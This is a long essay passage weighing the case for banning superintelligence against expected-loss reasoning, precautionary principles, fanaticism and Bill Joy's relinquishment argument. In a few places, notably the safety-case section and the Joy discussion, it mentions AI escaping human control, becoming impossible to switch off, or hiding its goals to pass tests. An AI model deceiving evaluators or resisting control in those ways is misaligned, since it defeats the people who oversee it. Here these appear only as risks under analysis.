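The first formula treats a ban as expensive but safe. A ban could itself lead to an existential loss, for example if enforcing it started a war from which humanity never recovered, or if people lacked the AI that would have stopped an engineered plague. Let q be the chance of that. The expected loss without a ban is p × L, and with a ban it is q × L + C. The ban is better when

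(p − q) × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives p − q > C/L. As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, and all that matters is whether p is greater than q.

The table shows the net benefit of a ban in lives, with C again at 100 million.

| Risk without a ban (p) | Risk from the ban (q) | If L is 8 billion lives | If L is 10²³ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | +700 million | +10²² |
| 2% | 1% | −20 million | +10²¹ |
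| 1% | 2% | −180 million | −10²¹ |

When L is 8 billion, the cost of the ban determines whether it is worthwhile in the case where the danger is 2 per cent and the ban carries a 1 per cent risk. When L is 10²³, the cost is too small to show. The ban in the bottom row would be a disastrous choice even if it cost nothing.

Someone who believes the stakes are this large should therefore try to minimise existential risk from all sources. This supports much of the case for a ban. If p is greater than q, almost any loss that humanity could recover from would be worth bearing, including a long depression or the deaths of a billion people. But it does not justify a ban at any cost, because a ban carries existential risks of its own.

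The same test applies to each step of enforcement. Suppose a treaty would cut AI risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent without creating any new danger. Bombing data centres in countries that refused to sign would cut it further, to 3 per cent, but with a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that humanity never recovered from. The treaty would be worth having, but the bombing would raise the total risk to about 5 per cent. A government that had promised to stop AI whatever the consequences would still bomb the data centres.

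A ban that only partly works must meet a stricter test, because p should include only the risk the ban removes. If the danger is 10 per cent and the ban halves it, q must be below 5 per cent.

Nobody knows p or q well. Estimates of p range from negligible to more than 90%, and q has received much less attention. When L is 10²³, an error of a thousandth of a percentage point in either one matters more than all the ordinary downsides of a ban combined. With stakes this large, the decision depends entirely on p and q, the quantities people are worst at estimating.

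### Why the argument favours delay over a permanent ban

A permanent ban on superintelligence might itself count as an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth.

Whether a permanent ban is better than going ahead depends on the share of the future's value that requires superintelligence, f, and the probability that going ahead would lose everything, p. A permanent ban gives up f for certain, so its expected loss is smaller only if f is less than p. If p is 10 per cent, a permanent ban is the worse choice when more than a tenth of the future's value depends on superintelligence.

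Bostrom's figures suggest that f could be very close to 1. His estimate with simulated people is 10¹⁵ times his estimate without them. A ban on superintelligence might have to forbid simulated people too, since fast enough ones could start improving themselves, and by Bostrom's estimates we would then lose nearly everything. Someone who thinks ordinary humans could settle the galaxy by themselves, or who doubts that simulated lives are worth much, will estimate a much lower f.

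A long delay avoids the problem. Waiting a thousand years would lose about a millionth of a billion-year future. If people used the time to cut the danger from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the gain would be about 90,000 times the loss. *Astronomical Waste* is therefore a good argument for a conditional moratorium, even a very long one, but not for a ban that nothing can lift. A permanent ban that later governments could repeal would fall in between, since it would amount to a delay of unknown length.

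Some costs also grow with L, so they still matter however large L is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper that argues against maxipok, gives an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent controls would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99 per cent of what it could be, compared with 95 per cent with the government. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although it is the worse option.

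A ban on superintelligence might work the same way. If enforcing it meant permanent surveillance that made life 5 per cent worse for ever, the ban would have to reduce existential risk by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile, however large the future was.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, objected that maxipok cannot be false, because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. That is a fair defence of maxipok for everyday use, such as choosing between research grants, but it gives less support for basing a permanent global law on it.

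### How bad extinction would be

Almost all of Bostrom's L consists of people who do not exist yet. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be a loss if these people never existed. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Émile Torres (2025) sorts their views by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

On what Torres calls an equivalence view, human extinction is bad only because of what happens to people during it. If a superintelligence killed everyone, that would be as bad as 8 billion deaths and the suffering that came with them, perhaps including a special despair among people who knew they were the last. The absence of people afterwards would not make it worse, so extinction would not be bad if it happened because everyone freely decided not to have children.

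On a further-loss view, the empty world is also a loss, and possibly a much greater one. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, calculates the losses. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a population of 10 billion, the war with survivors would lose just under 8,000 billion years of human life, assuming that humanity recovers within a thousand years, and the war that kills everyone would lose more than a million times as much.

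There are also pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, because of human suffering or the damage people do to nature. Most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring that about.

Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone. Torres still thinks there may be very strong reasons to do everything we can to avoid extinction, because the catastrophe itself would be so horrible. On an equivalence view, though, L stays at around 8 billion lives plus suffering, so the cost of a ban can still determine whether the ban is justified. A defender of absolute precaution who relies on an unlimited L needs a further-loss view.

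Torres also points out an ambiguity in the word "humanity". Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence built on Earth. If the superintelligence killed everyone and then flourished, humanity in that sense would have survived. Someone who wants a ban in order to protect human beings therefore cannot rely on Bostrom's astronomical numbers alone. They also have to show that the AI's future would be worth much less than ours.

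Even on a further-loss view, L might be smaller than it looks, because a civilisation that survives one danger may be destroyed by the next. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, in a simple model of this, removing all of this century's extinction risk is worth at most one century of human life. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The future is then worth 9 centuries on average, or 10 if this century's risk is removed. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, the figures are 99 and 100, so the gain is still one century.

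L becomes astronomical again if the danger is temporary. If the risk were 10 per cent this century but only 0.01 per cent in each later one, removing this century's risk would be worth about a thousand centuries. People who want to build superintelligence often hope that it will make the world lastingly safe. A ban would not obviously do so, because somebody could break it in any later century. Defenders of a ban therefore need to explain how the world eventually becomes safe, which they can do more clearly if the ban ends once people can control superintelligence than if it is permanent.

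### Pascal's Wager

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they cannot tell whether God exists. He reasoned that believers give up little and may gain an infinite reward, while disbelievers risk an infinite loss. Critics of absolute precaution say the argument for it is faulty in the same way, because it treats the stakes as so large that they justify any sacrifice.

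Max More made this charge in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an essay for the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. He was answering Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had called for relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies and the pursuit of knowledge that people judged too dangerous. More accepted that relinquishment would be rational if it greatly reduced the odds of extinction and did little harm. But he thought that Joy, like Pascal, "loads the dice". More saw practically no chance that the whole world would comply, and he thought relinquishment would do enormous harm by prolonging the suffering of billions of people whom the technologies might help. He also thought partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely, by disarming responsible people and leaving powerful tools to those full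 of hatred.

His last point, the strongest of the three, is an early version of the claim that q is greater than p. A defender who believes L is large enough can accept any finite sacrifice, including the lost cures, but can't justify a ban that raises the chance of the loss it is supposed to prevent. Pascal's wager has a similar problem, since there might be a god who punishes believers.

More added that survival alone was not enough for him. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, he did not think it would necessarily be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. This argument contradicts premise 3, but it is less persuasive than his point about disarmament, because an extinct humanity would not make any progress either.

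### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that any nonzero chance of a prize, however small, is better than any sure benefit if the prize is large enough. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Anyone who goes by expected value has to pick the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

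Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson notes that Bostrom himself has argued compellingly against fanatical choices when a person is deciding only for their own benefit. But Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. He starts with an argument from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Saving 10 billion people with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one person for certain. Another slight drop in probability seems worthwhile if the number of people saved rises enough. After about 14 million such trades, each of which looked like an improvement, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million.

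Avoiding that result requires refusing one of the trades, however large the prize, or denying that a series of improvements leads to something better. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain choices has at least one of three faults. "Reckless" theories recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. "Timid" theories permit passing up any gain, however large, to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The rest can rank one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

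Absolute precaution is reckless if it gives up guaranteed benefits for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a vast future. It can be timid at the same time, if it also gives up everything superintelligence could bring in order to avoid a one-in-a-trillion danger.

One way to be moderately timid is to suppose that there is a limit to how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in peace, and suggests that by ordinary intuition, no better future would be worth a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. If value has a limit, so does L, and the ban is not justified when p is small enough. The drawback is that extra lives then count for less as the total gets closer to the limit. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism can make today's right choice depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, because the number of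 good lives lived there may affect how close we are to the limit.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, offers a simpler answer. It argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can set it aside when it leads to paradox, as they have done for most of history. If that is right, the expected-loss argument for a ban at any cost fails, but ordinary reasons to fear a disaster remain.

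Wilkinson's defence is also weaker for a global ban than for a charitable gift. A common reason to follow expected value is that it works well over many repeated choices. Some object that each of us lives only once. Wilkinson replies that countless people make separate decisions, so even long shots will eventually succeed for the world as a whole. But there may be only one decision about whether to allow an intelligence explosion, and if it caused extinction, nobody could try again.

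### A 10 per cent risk is not tiny

Many people who want a ban would say none of this applies to them, because they do not think the danger is remote. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates about a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of annihilation above 95 per cent.

This is a good answer to the comparison with Pascal. Nobody calls it fanatical to act on a one-in-ten chance of death. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 800 million deaths even if future generations count for nothing, and governments would be right to make very large sacrifices to avoid it. But a defender who gives this answer gives up the claim that a ban is worth any cost, because preventing an expected 800 million deaths does not justify a measure that would certainly kill a billion people. To remove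 that limit, the defender has to bring back an unlimited L, and the problems of fanaticism and of the ban's own risk return with it.

It also matters how much difference each decision makes. If a small country's ban would lower the world's risk from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent, it has a one in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome. The ban would then save 80,000 lives on average, which would justify a considerable sacrifice but nothing close to an unlimited one.

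### How caution can reverse the conclusion

All these calculations value a gamble at its average result, but many sensible people do not. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, under which cautious people may give more weight to bad outcomes and less to good ones.

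Pettigrew found that caution can weaken the case for preventing extinction, because extinction is not the worst thing that could happen. He considers four futures and a donation that slightly reduces the risk of extinction. The last column gives the change in probability in units of one in ten billion.

| Future | Value, in years of very happy life | Probability | Effect of the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
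| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 |

The donation makes a long miserable future slightly more likely, because an effort to secure a long happy future may make the future long without making it happy. On average, the donation still does as much good as about two billion years of very happy life.

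In Buchak's theory, a cautious person shrinks the probability of doing at least a certain amount of good. Pettigrew raises that probability to a power n, where n = 1 means no special caution. At n = 1.5, an even chance shrinks to about 35 per cent, so the birdwatcher would accept 35 certain species instead of the gamble on 100. Because the long happy future is so unlikely, a small increase in its probability then counts for only 0.0015 times its actual size, while the same increase for the miserable future counts for 1.5 times its size, so the happy future's threefold advantage disappears. Pettigrew calculates that for any n above 1.5, the donation is worse than doing nothing, which is worse than helping to bring about a peaceful end to humanity.

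He then argues that this might apply even to people who are not cautious. Suppose a climber is leading seven others up a mountain, all roped together, and must decide, without consulting them, whether to press on or turn back. Three of the eight would turn back and five would take the risk. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm others should give more weight to the cautious among them. He does not recommend extinction. In the abstract of the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he says that many readers will take the result to show that something is wrong with the argument's assumptions, but he remains agnostic.

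Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each part of this reasoning. They argue that if people feel the leader should turn back, a more natural explanation is that it seems wrong to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They claim only that the example gives little support to Pettigrew's extra weight for the cautious, not that such a duty exists. They also point out that our choices affect who will be born and how cautious those people will be, so there is no fixed group of future people whose attitudes we could follow. Their most practical objection is that even a very cautious person has better ways to prevent a miserable future than ending humanity, such as working against permanent dictatorship. For the same reduction in the risk of misery, making good futures more likely is always better than making extinction more likely.

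That objection is convincing, but caution does not automatically favour a ban on superintelligence. A very cautious person would fear an AI that kept people alive in misery even more than one that killed them, which is a reason to support a ban. But the same person would also fear a world government that enforced the ban and could never be removed.

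## What the precautionary principle can and cannot justify

Comparing expected losses helps little if nobody trusts the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people have good evidence for the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. The roll of a fair die is a risk, while the existence of an afterlife is uncertain. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, points out that most decisions fall in between. Generals, for example, can reasonably think one plan more likely to succeed than another, even though they expect surprises. The danger from superintelligence and the danger from a ban are both close to the uncertain end.

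The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. The principle first appeared in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. Much of its appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger because no one had proved that asbestos caused lung disease. By the time they had proof, it was too late to prevent severe harm.

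### Harm, evidence and response

Nearly every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a harm to avoid, a level of evidence that it might happen, and a response. How much a version forbids depends on how each part is defined.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use the doubt as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
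| Strong: Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | A threat, with incomplete proof of cause and effect | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof |
| Absolute: Seas at Risk conference, 1994 | A serious enough worst case | A small amount of doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

The Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, contains the weakest version of the principle. It says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for putting off "cost-effective measures". Governments can still weigh costs against benefits, and Clarke thinks the wording mainly stops them from ignoring risks that science hasn't yet proved. For superintelligence, this version rebuts the argument that governments should do nothing until someone proves that AI could end humanity. It could support compulsory tests, and even a moratorium if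 it was worth the cost. It can't support a ban at any cost, because whether a measure is cost-effective depends on its cost.

Not everyone seems to follow even weak versions of the precautionary principle, though the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers them trivial on the grounds that everyone does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel found that governments had repeatedly delayed action on real dangers until the harm was serious. He also found that in many of the cases critics give as examples of excessive caution, governments had not regulated at all. In most of the others, they had taken only mild steps that were easy to undo, such as requiring a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel's findings are good evidence for acting early when the action places little burden on people and is reversible, which would not be true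 of a permanent worldwide ban.

The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Clarke notes that its strictness depends on how much proof is required. It is hardly stricter than the Rio Declaration if developers only have to show that the likely benefits exceed the likely costs, but it amounts to a ban if they have to show that there is no risk of serious harm. The statement also requires examining all the alternatives, so officials applying it would have to consider what a ban might lead to.

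The Seas at Risk declaration has no such requirement. If the worst case is bad enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop the activity, whatever its benefits or the dangers of stopping it. This is absolute precaution, and applying it to superintelligence leads to a ban at any cost.

### Why strict versions forbid everything

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that people can imagine a catastrophe on either side of a decision. His example, which Clarke retells, was the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. Climate change might be disastrous, so a strict precautionary rule requires the United States to cut its emissions. But deep cuts might cause a global depression, then chaos and the end of American democracy, so the same rule forbids them.

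Enforcing a ban on superintelligence could also cause a catastrophe, by starting a war. If any possible catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, then governments are forbidden both to allow superintelligence and to ban it.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong principle "literally paralyzing", because it rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between. He also counts a lost benefit as a possible harm, so the principle can contradict itself even if acting and not acting don't both risk catastrophe. Clarke illustrates this with a new drug. Years of testing protect patients from side effects, but if the drug works, some people will die waiting for it.

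Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they look at only some of the dangers. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Max More's proactionary principle is one answer to this neglect, since it weighs the harms of restricting a technology along with those of the technology itself. Some of Sunstein's diagnosis fits superintelligence. An AI that turns on its makers is a familiar film plot, while nobody can name the people who would have lived if someone had discovered a cure. But the same habits can also make people worry too little about human extinction, because it has never happened and they have no example to remember.

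In a 2005 paper, Clarke had already applied the argument to calls to halt research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes. Much the same fears had led Bill Joy to call for relinquishment. Clarke found that versions of the principle strict enough to justify serious restrictions contradict themselves, and that the consistent versions seem too weak to justify those restrictions. One fear at the time was "gray goo", tiny self-copying machines that consume living things. IEET's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* concluded that a strict form of the principle would clearly prohibit the research, although scientists could not yet tell whether gray goo was even possible. Because that form requires so little evidence, anyone who could imagine a catastrophe that nanotechnology would prevent could also use it to prohibit stopping the research.

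Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein is attacking a version hardly anyone holds. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a strong version that is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, whereas most actual wordings apply only to severe dangers. The dangers of acting and of not acting are also rarely equal. Steel therefore proposes a consistency test, which rejects any version that also forbids the precaution it recommends. Applying this test to AI would mean finding a level of evidence that the danger of superintelligence meets and the dangers of a ban do not. That may be possible for a treaty that countries join freely. It is much harder for a ban that governments enforce by bombing foreign data centres, because the bombing could lead to nuclear war, and the weapons for that already exist, while superintelligence does not.

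John Weckert and Jim Moor tried to avoid the contradiction by distinguishing harming people from failing to help them. Most people think it worse to drown a child than to fail to rescue one. By this reasoning, a company that builds a fatal AI does harm, while a government that forbids the AI mostly withholds a benefit, so the government should forbid it. Clarke answers that the duty not to harm is usually stronger, but not always. It seems right, for example, to knock out a well-meaning bystander with a rock if that is the only way to stop him from accidentally setting off a bomb. The distinction also doesn't help when both choices do harm, as they would if enforcing the ban started a war.

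### Maximin and the guaranteed minimum

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a different fix, which was to base precaution on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin compares options, it cannot forbid all of them. By itself, though, maximin is absurdly cautious. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin favours the tedious job because the plane might crash.

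Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions, the first three of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that people could hardly accept.
- The outcomes are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

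The case for precaution is stronger when reliable probabilities are lacking, as they are for superintelligence. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes one defence of pessimism in such cases, on which people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. But nobody has reliable probabilities for the dangers of a ban either, so anyone who assumes the worst about superintelligence because the evidence is thin should also assume the worst about a ban.

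Extinction is also unacceptable to almost everyone. Whether it is realistic depends on the arguments about goals and control, and Gardiner admits he has no good test for separating realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Clarke thinks it fails in many disputes where people appeal to precaution. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for instance, argue that the crops will not feed the world or that there are other ways to do it, not that feeding the world matters little. Gardiner treats these arguments as reasons to think the condition holds, which Clarke finds highly implausible. Gardiner has a point where other ways exist, because people who care a great deal about food can still care little about what the crops would add. Likewise, a supporter of a ban could argue that narrower AI, which the ban would still allow, can supply most of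 the medicines people hope to get from superintelligence. If narrower AI can't, the condition fails for anyone who badly wants those medicines.

A healthy person in a rich country may want to keep today's world as it is. But for someone dying of an incurable disease, the guaranteed minimum is death, and Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery that such a patient might reasonably choose. A transhumanist who hopes to end ageing would extend the comparison to everyone. A moratorium meets the condition better than a permanent ban because it only postpones the gains, though people who die in the meantime still lose them.

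Even people who are content with today's world cannot be sure that a ban would preserve it, because nuclear war, engineered plagues and violations of the ban would all remain possible. If extinction is a realistic outcome of both choices, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A supporter of the ban must then argue that extinction is realistic with superintelligence and unrealistic without it. That position could be defended, since a nuclear war might well leave survivors. But it relies on the claim that superintelligence is more likely than the ban to end humanity, and maximin was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

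Another cautious rule, minimax regret, can give the opposite answer. It picks the option whose greatest possible loss from choosing wrongly is smallest. By Bostrom's estimates, a future with simulated people could contain 10¹⁵ times as many lives as one without them. If only superintelligence makes the larger future possible, wrongly preventing it could lose about 10¹⁵ times as many future lives as wrongly allowing it, so minimax regret favors allowing it.

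| Choice | If superintelligence would be safe | If it would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| Ban it permanently | 1 | 1 |

Maximin favours the ban, whose worst outcome is 1 rather than 0. Minimax regret favours building, because people who build a fatal superintelligence lose 1 compared with the ban, while people who ban a safe one lose almost 10¹⁵. That answer could easily be reversed if only people alive today count. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case, which makes maximin the proper precautionary rule. He may be right about the word "precaution", but that gives no reason to prefer maximin when the two rules conflict. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of different practices match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does.

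### Ruin that adds up

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. For smaller harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A reactor accident can be terrible but usually stays local, so they would not apply the principle to small amounts of nuclear energy. Where ruin is possible, their rule is to "avoid at all costs", and they require whoever proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

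Taleb and colleagues' central argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If humanity runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1 per cent. They conclude that people should treat total ruin as if it were inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 per cent. Superintelligence could fit either pattern. If each more capable system carries its own 1 per cent risk, humanity has an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty of them, and developers would have no reason to stop at twenty. But people might face the danger only once, and a superintelligence that went well might protect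 them from other dangers.

Suppose, for illustration, that wars and plagues carry a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction every year, and that building superintelligence carries a one-off 10 per cent risk and then removes all the others. Never building it is safer over about the first 53 years, but more dangerous over any longer period. After 500 years without it, the chance of having survived is only 37 per cent. A ten-year delay would still be worthwhile on these figures if research in that time cut the risk of building from 10 per cent to 8.

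Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This argument has the same weakness as an unlimited L in the expected-loss argument, because a ban could cause ruin too.

A superintelligence that escaped human control would meet Taleb and colleagues' description of ruin, since it could act in every country at once and nobody could undo an extinction. When supporters of genetically modified crops cited famine as a reason to grow them, Taleb and colleagues compared this to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. A defender of a ban could give the same reply to someone who argues that a superintelligence might cure diseases. But the crops also show how broadly the principle can apply. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on them, and were wary even of a rice engineered to prevent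 vitamin A deficiency among poor people, because of risks they called largely unknown.

Their paper gives less support to a ban at any cost than the phrase "avoid at all costs" suggests. They warn that measures to ward off ruin can introduce new systemic risks, and they prefer removing the source of a threat to adding controls. Declining to build superintelligence fits this advice, as does closing a project that is trying to build it, but permanent surveillance of every large computer does not, nor does a world government with the power to strike any country that refuses to comply. Their version of the principle therefore supports not building superintelligence, but not enforcing that choice whatever the consequences.

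### What a proof of safety could be

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), an article in the magazine Nautilus, lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue that the burden of proof should fall on AI companies to show that their products are safe, not on the public to show that they are dangerous. With stakes this high, they find it unacceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence" that people can control an AI.

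They also think nobody can meet this demand. To control a superintelligence, people would have to explain and predict its choices, and verify both. Today's systems are black boxes, and predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do would take a mind equal to its own. In 2023 Hunt and Yampolskiy asked for a pause, but a pause that ends only with proof would never end if proof is impossible. Yampolskiy now draws that conclusion. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that a pause was not enough and that the ban had to be permanent. He compared lasting control to a "perpetual safety machine" that would never fail, however advanced the AI became.

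Hunt and Yampolskiy's case for impossibility is weaker than it looks. You can predict that a strong chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. Engineers can likewise sometimes prove that a program will never do a certain thing without predicting everything else it will do. Hunt and Yampolskiy also admit that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and ordinary software, so their standard would rule out nearly everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversing the burden of proof is commonly misunderstood as requiring absolute certainty. Proponents have to prove safety only up to some threshold, and how high to set it is open to debate.

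The most rigorous evidence would be a mathematical proof that a system cannot break a precise rule, such as one against sending data outside a closed network. A computer could check such a proof even if no person could follow it. But nobody has a precise definition of harming humanity, and a proof about software does not cover a faulty chip or a guard who takes a bribe.

Developers could also rely on tests. If a system passes n independent trials without failing, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. To show a failure rate below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure. Even that might be far too few. If the system made a million decisions a day, any of which could be fatal, a failure rate of one in a million would leave about a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first day without a fatal error. The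 tests must also resemble real use, and a system that was hiding its goals could still pass them all.

To rule out that kind of deception, developers would have to identify a system's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they could, a regulator could judge the proofs, tests and internal evidence together as a combined argument, which engineers call a safety case.

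No safety case would bring the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. A one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and a single important medicine could save more than that. A one in a hundred chance is an expected loss of 80 million. Choosing a threshold between them means weighing benefits against dangers, which absolute precaution forbids.

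The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden of proof. People who want to restrict an activity would have to give some evidence that it could do serious harm, and its proponents would have to supply information about it before getting approval. She points out that companies that may go ahead until someone proves harm have a reason not to look for it, while companies that must show safety have a reason to study it. This is a strong argument for putting most of the burden on AI developers, but only if they could meet the standard. If no evidence could lift a ban, a company would have no commercial reason to pay for the research.

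## The dispute among transhumanists over relinquishment

Bill Joy was not a transhumanist, but his call for relinquishment started an argument among transhumanists that has lasted a quarter of a century. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil. Joy designed microprocessors and software, and had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. After talking to Kurzweil, he estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that this would be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person.

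### Why Joy wanted to give up whole technologies

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included AI. Unlike earlier dangers, their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many." If a single self-copying device and its copies doubled in number every hour, there would be a billion after thirty hours.

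He also thought these technologies would be much easier to obtain than earlier weapons. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and chemical weapons usually took large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, so that a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. His argument applies better to using a finished AI system than to making one, because people can copy the system's files in minutes, but training the most advanced systems still takes enormous data centres.

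Self-replication is different from self-improvement. A virus can copy itself a billion times without becoming more intelligent, and a machine could design a better successor without copying itself. Joy did expect intelligent robots to make "evolved copies" of themselves, but most of his fears would remain even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. He took one scenario from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted in a book. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Another came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that robot industries in a free market would bid up the prices of energy and materials until humans could not afford to live.

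Joy relied on two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows a risk of nearly half, and added that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy does not give a period for either figure, and neither is about AI in particular. Both are informed opinions, and neither can be used to work out how much giving up one technology would reduce the risk. Joy's essay also describes a better-founded estimate. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation cut the chance to three in a million. They could calculate the risk because they understood the physics, whereas nobody in 2000 had a theory for calculating the danger of intelligent robots.

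Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. Defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the whole planet, might malfunction and attack the living things they were supposed to protect. He therefore favoured relinquishment, which he described as limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

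Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons later built on that decision. The Americans had realised that such weapons would take great effort to invent but that others could then copy them easily, so their own research would create new threats to them. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose files a spy could steal. But biological weapons had almost no commercial uses, and Joy admitted that the three technologies he was worried about had many. He also recalled that the United States failed in 1946 to have nuclear weapons work put under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the American plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

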